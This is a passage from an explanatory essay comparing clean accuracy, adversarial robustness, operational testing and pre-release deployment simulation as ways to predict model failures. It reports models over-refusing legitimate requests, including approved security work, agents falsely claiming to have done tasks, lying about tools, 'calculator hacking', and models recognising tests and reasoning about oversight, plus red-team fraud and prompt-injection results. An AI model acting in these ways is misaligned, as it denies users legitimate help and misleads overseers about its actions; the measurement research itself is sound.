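Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, two common measures of calibration, the Brier score and root-mean-square calibration error, had correlations with accuracy of 95.5% and 20.1%, respectively. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A developer can therefore improve the score without making the model's confidence any more trustworthy.

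Robust accuracy has a similar weakness, because

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × share of correct answers that survive the attack

Suppose 70% of a model's correct answers survive an attack. If its clean accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, its robust accuracy rises from 56% to 63%, even though its correct answers are as easy to overturn as before. Under the incentive argument, developers should therefore report the share of correct answers that survive instead of robust accuracy. This share is 1 minus the attack success rate on inputs the model gets right.

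Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. Random numbers would also have a low correlation. Even a score that gives developers the right incentive may not help a hospital predict how often a model will be wrong next year.

### Robust accuracy as a floor

There is also a purely logical case for robust accuracy if a developer may publish only one number. Because the permitted set A(xᵢ) includes the unaltered input, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. More generally, take any rule for picking one version x′ᵢ of each input from its set. Then

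robust accuracy ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ]

A robust accuracy of 70% guarantees at least 70% accuracy when inputs are left alone (clean accuracy), when random noise within the limit is added to them, and when only every tenth input is attacked. Clean accuracy gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a model with 95% clean accuracy could have a much lower robust accuracy.

The guarantee is mathematically correct, but it covers only the permitted set of alterations, not rotated pictures or scans from a new machine. One criticism of the field that Woodside and Hendrycks list is that most research uses particular kinds of alteration and neglects unforeseen attacks. Carlini and colleagues make a more modest case for testing with small alterations. They think a model that fails such a test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, but they do not take a pass as evidence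 that it will resist them.

A stronger attack could push accuracy below the published adversarial figure, though clean accuracy on the same test will be at least that high. Certified methods prove that no permitted alteration of a given input changes the model's answer, so their figures are true lower limits. Croce and colleagues note that these limits often greatly underestimate a model's robustness, which is why RobustBench leaves them out. In one example from FAR.AI's essay, a leading method's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.8% to 54.6% when the size of the permitted change tripled. The proofs also apply only to the inputs the researchers checked, not to the new ones a model will receive in use.

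### When robustness is worth its cost

Robust accuracy is a floor that can be far below a model's normal accuracy. A model with 50% robust accuracy may have a clean accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%, and training a model to resist attacks usually lowers its clean accuracy. Bunzel measured this loss for 186 attack-trained models. Where published scores existed for an ordinary model of exactly the same design, the attack-trained models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, a version of the small-picture test with 100 categories. Those figures are for attacks that may change every pixel slightly. Papers on robust models usually give the model's clean and robust accuracy, but rarely what an ordinary model would have achieved, so readers cannot tell how much clean accuracy was lost.

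Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose model A has 95% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and model B has 85% and 70%. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs, then

accuracy of A = 95(1 − q) + 50q = 95 − 45q

accuracy of B = 85(1 − q) + 70q = 85 − 15q

B is ahead when 30q > 10, that is, when q, the share of inputs attacked, exceeds one third. The ranking on either metric alone is the same whatever the value of q, with B first on robust accuracy and A first on clean accuracy. Few systems face attacks on a third of their inputs, so on these numbers A is usually the better choice.

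The result changes if mistakes under attack do more harm. Let such a mistake cost c times as much as an ordinary one. B's advantage under attack is 20 points and its disadvantage otherwise is 10, so B is better when

q > 10 / (10 + 20c)

The threshold falls to 4.8% with c = 10 and to 0.5% with c = 100. A bank that loses a few pence on an ordinary error and thousands of pounds on a successful fraud should choose B even if attacks are rare. Carlini and colleagues describe the opposite case, where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, so any loss of clean accuracy may be too much.

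The same calculation works for real models. For each test in Bunzel's study, the table compares the most robust model with the most accurate ordinary (not adversarially trained) model. The calculation assumes that the ordinary model misclassifies every attacked image, which is close to what researchers find for such models, and that all errors are equally serious.

| Test | Most robust model, clean (%) | Most robust model, robust (%) | Best ordinary model, clean (%) | Attacked share above which the robust model wins |
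|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 | 32% |

These thresholds apply to an attacker who knows the model completely. They would probably be higher for an attacker who knows less, because the ordinary model would still get some answers right.

The share of attacked inputs may also depend on the model, because attackers prefer easy targets. If they attacked only A, B would be ahead once they attacked more than 22% of A's inputs, instead of 33%. A model's test scores don't show what share of its inputs will be attacked, so that estimate has to come from knowledge of the setting, such as past fraud rates. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives worked examples of how to turn benchmark scores into estimates of risk in deployment, a step that most leaderboards leave to the reader.

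### The chatbot that refuses everything

The floor argument does not apply to attack success rate, the usual adversarial score for chatbots, because a chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) says that a reduction in attack success "means nothing without its false-positive cost". The paper tests a safeguard on several open models and also counts how often they refuse harmless prompts that sound risky. One model refused 32% of these and another 3%, with or without the safeguard, a difference that attack success rates would not show.

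The problem also affects leading models. In He and colleagues' fraud experiment, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of the seven agents, at 7.1%. But it also refused 32.1% of the 84 harmless tasks that the researchers wrote to test how it handled legitimate requests, and not many people would keep using an agent that refused that often.

Models sometimes refuse requests from people working on security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an officially approved cyber defense competition, where every request was legitimate. A safety-focused model refused 19.5% of requests, a frontier model 10.2% and an open-source model 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them, which suggests that they reacted more to vocabulary than to purpose.

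An agent can also score well without noticing or refusing an attack. He and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent loses money or leaks information, so an agent that falls for the fraud but fails to send the money counts as having resisted. They separately count cases where an agent claims to have done something it didn't do, such as make a transfer. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 1,038 such claims over 316 Chinese-language tasks, in which its attack success rate was only 11.7%. A low rate can therefore partly reflect incompetence, though the published totals don't show how often agents fell for the fraud but failed to complete the action.

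In the same experiment, adding five explicit safety rules to GPT-5.6-Sol's instructions cut its attack success rate on the Chinese tasks from 34.8% to 10.8%, but the share of forged material it failed to recognise as fake rose from 50.4% to 63.5%. The rules made the agent more careful about what it did but no better at spotting forgeries, so it might still be vulnerable to a fraud that the rules don't cover.

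A stricter measure would count a task as a success only if the agent does what its user asked and resists every attack, so an agent that refused everything would score zero. If the permitted attacks include the case of no attack, this score can never exceed the agent's ordinary success rate, and the floor argument holds again. For systems that may decline to answer, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how much clean accuracy falls as the system rejects inputs more readily. Unlike a single attack success rate, this plot lets a user choose how readily the system should reject inputs.

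### What developers and regulators report

Most reports give both kinds of score. RobustBench puts the adversarial metric first, ranking models by robust accuracy and listing clean accuracy in the next column. Another column gives the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model, in case an outside attack does better than the standard one. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives attack success rates for prompt injection along with accuracy on ordinary questions.

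In a different area, FAR.AI has also argued for reporting two results together. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* asks companies to publish what a model can do without its safeguards as well as how it behaves with them. A model that complies with a dangerous chemistry request is a bigger worry if it can answer correctly. As an illustration, FAR.AI applied thresholds of 60% for accuracy on hazardous questions and 20% for compliance to four models, but stressed that the thresholds were arbitrary.

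Official guidance also separates the two kinds of testing. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, has a companion report on AI agents with separate principles called "Validated Deployment" and "Adversarial Resilience".

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it. Providers must state their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, guard against attacks that include adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum score for accuracy or robustness, and it doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

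## The case for testing on a sample of expected use

Clean accuracy depends on the mix of inputs in the test set, and adversarial metrics depend on the inputs an attacker finds. Neither set of inputs has to resemble what users will send. On the third view, evaluators should predict how a model will behave in use by running it on a sample of that use and counting the failures. The idea is older than deep learning and comes from engineers who had to estimate how often ordinary software would fail.

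### Weighting failures by use

An operational profile is a list of the things people do with a system, with the probability of each. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed that developers use it to decide where to put their effort, including their testing. In slides on the method, Musa (1999) gives part of the profile of a telephone system, in which fax calls made up 15% of operations. If pₖ is the share of use that is of kind k, and λₖ is how often the system fails on that kind, then

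failure rate in use = Σₖ pₖ λₖ

Keep the 15% for faxes, treat everything else as voice calls, and invent failure rates for two competing systems:

| Kind of call | Share of use | System A fails | System B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 85% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Fax | 15% | 4% | 1% |

System A fails on 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 4 = 0.77% of calls, and system B on 1%. A tester who tried equal numbers of each kind would measure 2.1% for A and 1% for B, and would wrongly recommend B. If the profile changed so that faxes rose above 21% of calls, B would be the better choice.

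Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the formula to neural networks in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They point out that ordinary accuracy testing is a special case of the formula, but that the data often don't match the mix of inputs in real use, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples for every category so that the model learns them all.

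Zhao and colleagues' own method divides the space of possible inputs into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer. For each cell, they multiply the estimated share of use that falls there by the estimated chance that the classifier gets a random input from it wrong, then add up the results. A toy problem with two numbers per input took 62,500 cells, and a photograph has thousands of numbers. They list scale among the method's unsolved problems, along with the shortage of labelled data.

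Software engineers had argued for years over whether to test by hunting for failures or by sampling from expected use, which Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call debug testing and operational testing. One school of development had largely given up debug testing, which disturbed experienced developers of flight-control software. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl and colleagues worked out mathematically which approach leaves a program more reliable once its developers have fixed every failure the tests found, and showed that it can be either one. Debug testing does better if testers guess correctly where the bugs are, but it can also find many failures that users would almost never meet, and fixing those barely changes the failure rate. Operational testing tends to find the most frequent failures first.

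Operational testing has a clearer advantage for prediction, because only it gives a defensible estimate of the program's current reliability. A tester who searched for bugs and found twelve has learned little about how often users will run into one. But Frankl and colleagues measure a bug's importance only by how often it causes a failure, not by how much harm the failure does. They suggest repeating the analysis for each level of severity.

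Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) make the same complaint about adversarial examples in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*. They warn that testers may waste effort on examples that are unrealistic or almost never occur, and propose searching for those that users are relatively likely to meet.

A buyer can also compare a failure rate per use with a requirement. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) made this comparison for the best ImageNet classifiers of the time and put them at the lowest of the four levels in a general industrial standard for safety equipment. A classifier that handled ten pictures a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to fail less than once in a thousand hours, the loosest numerical target in the aviation standards that Lohn lists. Even this comparison overstates the classifiers' reliability, because their scores came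 from held-out pictures rather than pictures encountered in operation.

### Random alterations instead of the worst one

Probabilistic robustness brings some of this thinking to altered inputs. Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if a single permitted alteration fools the model, whether one alteration in ten does so or one in a trillion. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, propose measuring how often a random alteration causes a failure. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting input x, and let s(x) be zero or more when the network does the wrong thing on it. Then

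probability of failure = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx

The formula gives zero for a network with no chance of failing. For every other network, it measures how robust the network is, where a formal proof would only show that a failure exists. Webb and colleagues think most applications have some acceptable level of risk. Their example is a network that identifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly never be perfect, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to sell.

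Plain random sampling rarely finds very improbable failures, so Webb and colleagues estimate their probability in stages. They measure how often randomly altering an input brings the network partway towards a mistake, then how often further changes to the inputs that got that far bring it closer, and multiply these proportions. Six stages with a 1 in 10 chance each give an estimate of one in a million, without millions of tests.

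Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turned the idea into a score for a whole test set. They choose a tolerance ρ and count the images x that the model classifies correctly under at least a share 1 − ρ of random alterations δ:

probabilistic accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ P(f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ) ≥ 1 − ρ ]

They also designed a training method to improve this score. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ρ = 0.01, where every pixel can change by up to 8/255. The last column is probabilistic accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is roughly the share of correctly classified images that stay correctly classified.

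| Training | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Probabilistic, all images (%) | Probabilistic, images right unaltered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 1.3 | 79.2 | 83.9 |
| On attacked images | 84.4 | 47.1 | 82.3 | 97.6 |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.8 | 0.7 | 88.6 | 94.4 |

The third model gets 88.6% of images right under nearly all random alterations but only 0.7% under attack. Someone who expected random noise would choose this model, but they would dismiss it if they saw only the attack results.

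A larger comparison favours training on attacked images. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 229 models on seven datasets and found that this training usually gave higher probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. Methods that trained on random alterations gave almost no protection against strong attacks. Zhang and colleagues disagree with Robey and colleagues partly because they use a different denominator. They count only images that the model classifies correctly to begin with, arguing that consistently giving a wrong answer is not robustness. But the formula above already scores a misclassified image as zero, so leaving it out removes the penalty for ordinary mistakes. The last column shows that this change alone is enough to put the attack-trained model first.

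Counting over all images seems the better way to predict behaviour in use, since a mistake is just as bad for the user if the network would have made it without any alteration. Attack training helps when the noise is stronger than expected. Zhang and colleagues trained networks for alterations of about 0.03 of the brightness range, then tested them with uniform noise of 0.12. Correctly classified images stayed correct 94.9% of the time for a network trained on attacked images, 70.5% for one trained on uniform noise and 47.1% for an ordinary one. The attack-trained network still does better than the other two after accounting for its lower clean accuracy.

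Most of this work takes p(x) from a standard distribution, such as uniform noise in a small box around each photograph. In real use, photographs are also blurred, overexposed or aimed the wrong way. Probabilistic robustness therefore weights inputs by probability, as an operational profile does, but the probabilities usually don't come from observations of use.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

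The developer of a chatbot does have those observations in its logged conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such logs to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
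2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for the grader, here another language model, and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers removed identifying details and included only conversations from users who allow this use. They excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover a large share of ChatGPT's use but not all of it.

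They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content the models should not produce, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. One of these, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, is using the web browser to do sums while telling the user it was a search.

Williams and colleagues filed a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered the final set on April 20, after the release but a day before they could see any outcomes. For the earlier models, they ran the procedure retrospectively.

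The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed no change from the previous model. The other came from a test set that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. That test set contains real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and it covers only nine of the content categories.

Among those categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). The simulation's accuracy was 84% when all tracked categories were included. Four of the 13 cases come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast, in which the simulation predicted all four directions correctly and the hard prompts predicted two.

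Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content. In every release, models produced none on the hard prompts for that category, so the test predicted no change, while the rate in real use rose 18-fold, then fell by more than half, then rose more than fivefold. A small test set on which every model scores perfectly can't detect a behaviour that occurs once or twice in 100,000 replies. In the ten cases where the hard prompts did predict a direction, they were right seven times and the simulation was right nine times.

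### Where the forecasts went wrong

The simulation was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour seen 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming nothing would change (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

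| Behaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation forecast. The simulation also forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the hacking tripled too, so that forecast was 21 times too low.

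Williams and colleagues note that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most want to know about these large changes, but nobody can tell before release which categories will have them, so developers can act only on the changes the simulation predicts. By the paper's rounded figures, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from the previous model's rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it beat the no-change forecast in four of them.

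To predict a direction, the researchers compared simulated rates for the old and new models, so any bias common to both simulations cancelled out. That bias remains when they compare a simulated rate with a real one, which is why their predictions of rates were less accurate than their predictions of direction.

To find where the errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages were exactly right in this test, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay itself. Errors from the replay accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the replies in the simulation and the software that serves ChatGPT.

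Tool use is harder to test this way because an agent asked to repair a program may make hundreds of tool calls, and the results depend on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, then showed a judge model a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

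This is encouraging, though GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and a model may be poor at spotting details it made up. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. The paper gives a forecast for the next model, GPT-5.5, but doesn't report outcomes.

### Hard prompts and live attackers

The comparison that produced the 92% and 54% figures covered only one kind of adversarial testing, a fixed list of hard prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. Nobody searched for weaknesses in the new model or changed approach after a refusal. Both methods also had to predict the rate of misbehaviour in everyday use, which a random sample of everyday use should be good at predicting. The experiment did not test which method better predicts what a determined attacker could make GPT-5.4 do. The logs presumably contain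 some jailbreak attempts, but people wrote those for the previous model, and the replay stops after one reply.

The hard prompts were also at a disadvantage in predicting rates, because the researchers converted test scores to rates using a separate line for each category, fitted to just three earlier models. The simulation gave the better rate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The correction improved the hard prompts' results, so it did not favour the researchers' own method.

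Williams and colleagues recommend keeping adversarial tests for rare and severe failures. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure anything that happens in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so forecasting rarer failures takes other methods.

A sample of past use also becomes less representative when a new tool, a world event or the start of the school year changes what people ask. In the GPT-5 series, such changes mattered less than the researchers expected, but none of these releases gave users something radically new to do. The researchers also found that a single model's misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts its models' instructions after release. This variation limits how accurate any forecast made on release day can be.

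### Models that recognise a test

A replayed conversation has the advantage that, unlike nearly every other test, it doesn't look like a test. If a model behaves well because it has worked out that someone is testing it, a low failure rate predicts little about how it will behave with users.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. For every kind of conventional test, including public coding and mathematics benchmarks and tests for scheming, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The mislabelled real conversations were often ones where people were casually trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Its explanations mostly mentioned obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write the answer to a file called solution.py.

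A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how it was being graded or overseen. They found such thoughts in 62% to 76% of transcripts from the tests for scheming and cheating, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. A monitoring model also judged more often in the conventional tests that these thoughts had affected what GPT-5.2 did.

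The replays in this experiment used GPT-5.2's own past conversations. In an actual forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and a new model might conceivably notice that they aren't in its style. The method also depends on the model's reasoning being honest, because several of the dishonesty categories are hard to grade otherwise. A future model that reasoned less openly could appear to misbehave less than it does.

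### Public conversations in place of private logs

Only the developer has the logs, so an outside auditor cannot repeat any of this directly. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations with each of five OpenAI models and compared the rates in 19 categories with those in real use.

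The old WildChat conversations were good enough to separate common failures from rare ones, even though about two thirds had no more than two user messages and 3% were only a greeting. They were too imprecise to predict a rate. Across categories and models, the correlation between the WildChat rate and the real one was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, also did it in response to WildChat messages at a rate similar to the real one, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote those messages.

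Williams and colleagues, who used three of the models, found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private logs. WildChat correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat did worst on the behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including calculator hacking, and the errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. People in 2023 were mostly chatting, so their conversations seldom give a model a chance to misuse a tool.

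Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the conversations with 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. This meant an OpenAI model was judging competitors' models, though the ranking hardly changed when they used a different OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios designed to bring out serious misconduct such as deception or resisting oversight. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

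The agreement between the two methods is odd, because one samples ordinary chat and the other, Petri, tests for serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to high-stakes situations. Their more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much, largely determine a model's overall Petri score. In that case, both methods would be measuring general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence that ordinary conversations can predict the serious misconduct Petri is meant to find.

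## When clean accuracy fails to predict performance on changed data

The lines fitted by Miller and colleagues are good evidence for ranking models by clean accuracy, but the fit was poor on some of their data, including a hospital's tissue slides. Later studies describe several ways this ranking can fail. Models with the same clean accuracy sometimes perform very differently after a shift. In other cases, the model that does better on the clean test does worse on the changed data, so choosing by clean accuracy is worse than choosing at random.

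### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, but the models may have learned different things, and those differences may affect performance only on other data.

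A simple check is to train the same network several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment of this kind by McCoy and colleagues. (ID and OOD performance mean in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance, here clean and shifted accuracy.) McCoy and colleagues trained copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored similarly on the ordinary test but varied widely on a second, harder one. According to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, behaviour can vary between training runs even after developers have dealt with familiar problems such as badly curated training data.

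When underspecification leaves several models tied on clean accuracy, some of them may also do well on shifted data. A developer who runs a further test can pick one of those without giving up any clean accuracy.

### A shortcut that stops working

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, because the cows in its training images stand on grass and the camels on sand.

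Suppose a classifier can use the animal's shape or the background. The shape points to the right animal in 80% of pictures, wherever they come from. The background does so in 90% of the training and clean test pictures, but in only 10% of the new ones, which come from farms that keep camels on grass. A model goes by the background in a randomly chosen share s of pictures and by the shape in the rest. Then, in per cent,

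clean accuracy = 80(1 − s) + 90s = 80 + 10s

shifted accuracy = 80(1 − s) + 10s = 80 − 70s

| Share decided by background | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 82.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 |

These models fall exactly on the line shifted = 640 − 7 × clean, so accuracy on the new pictures is seven points lower for each extra point on the clean test.

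This can happen even if the shortcut doesn't reverse. If the background is right in p% of the new pictures, shifted accuracy is 80 + (p − 80)s. The line slopes down when p is below 80, because the background is then less reliable than the shape. If p only drops from 90 to 85, the models that rely most on the background are still the most accurate.

Small changes to the example give quite different patterns. If the background had been right in 80% of the training pictures, all five models would have a clean accuracy of 80%, but their shifted accuracies would still run from 10% to 80%, which is a case of underspecification. The pattern is different again if we keep the original pictures and every model uses the background half the time, but the models differ in how well they recognise shapes. A model with a shape accuracy of a% then has a clean accuracy of 0.5a + 45 and a shifted accuracy of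 0.5a + 5. Each extra point of clean accuracy now comes with an extra point of shifted accuracy, although the same pictures gave a steep downward line before. The direction of the line therefore depends on how the models differ from each other as well as on the data.

Researchers often study reversals with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured so that the colour partly predicts the answer. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three groups of images, where the correlation between colour and answer is +90%, +80% and −90%. Baseline methods kept high accuracy on the first two groups and did poorly on the third. Medical images can also contain shortcuts. Stanford HAI describes X-rays of collapsed lungs in which many patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after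 the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

### Memorised mistakes

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the usual correlation, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse on changed data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The relevant features indicate the correct label, so a network can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the example. Using these details may do little harm on clean data, but a shift that changes many of them at once can change the network's prediction.

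Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and answers according to the sign of the total. In a simplified case, the classifier gives the same weight w to each of m irrelevant features. The shift leaves the relevant features alone and pushes each irrelevant one against the classifier by γ on average, with random spread σ. If the total for some input was positive but no larger than C, and mwγ is at least C, the total stops being positive with probability at least

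1 − exp(−m(γ − C/(mw))² / (2σ²))

With w = 0.1, C = 1, γ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formula's lower bound on the failure rate is 0 for 20 irrelevant features, 34% for 30, 89% for 50 and more than 99.9% for 100. In simulations, more training data led the classifier to use more irrelevant features. When some labels were wrong, adding data therefore raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data.

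The effect also appeared in images. On Colored MNIST, clean and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. Sanyal and colleagues then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the category, and corrupted each label with 50% probability. Among networks that had memorised all the training labels, those with higher clean accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. The correlation between the two accuracies was positive when the labels were correct, and weaker but still positive when the labels were noisy and the networks hadn't fully memorised them, for instance because training stopped early.

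A 50% noise rate is extreme, and the researchers added both the noise and the regional shortcut themselves. In these image experiments, neither alone seems to have been enough to produce the result. It is most relevant to developers who collect labels automatically from the web and train until the model fits every label.

### Reversals that the choice of models can hide

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed reversals because of the models they compared. Their main evidence comes from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals used to test tumour detection. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They produced another 24,000 by training last layers in sets of 24,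 with a penalty that pushed the layers in each set to rely on different features.

Within each of the ten networks, the ordinary models with slightly higher clean accuracy nearly always had lower shifted accuracy. The pattern was much clearer in the deliberately varied models. Their shifted accuracy rose with clean accuracy and then fell, which suggests that beyond some point the models were fitting the peculiarities of the training hospitals.

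Teney and colleagues then repeated the plot more conventionally, keeping only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and putting all ten networks on one graph. The downward trends were no longer visible. Instead, the points formed a vertical band, one of the patterns Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The networks differed so much in their overall shifted accuracy that these differences hid the trend within each network. In the separate plots, the scale for one network ran from 45% to 70%, and the scale for another ran from 65% to 90%.

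Many studies also keep only the version of the model with the best clean accuracy from each training run. If clean accuracy trades off against performance on changed data, this discards the versions that would show it.

Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations between clean and shifted accuracy in four of five further datasets. In one, a small BERT model had to sort abstracts of research papers from different periods into 172 subjects. That dataset had no deliberately built-in shortcut, whereas the makers of another had swapped the backgrounds of bird pictures between training and testing. The trade-off may not be inherent in the data, because the best methods for Camelyon17 exceed both the highest clean accuracy and the highest shifted accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiment. Those methods use extra knowledge about the task.

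Clean accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how well a model detects inputs that belong to none of the known categories. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 56 versions of one ImageNet network with 21 detection methods. Detection improved with clean accuracy up to the level of the standard network, 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, which is too weak to call a reversal, but a developer who raises accuracy above the standard network's shouldn't expect detection to improve as well.

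### Benchmarks in which the shortcuts still work

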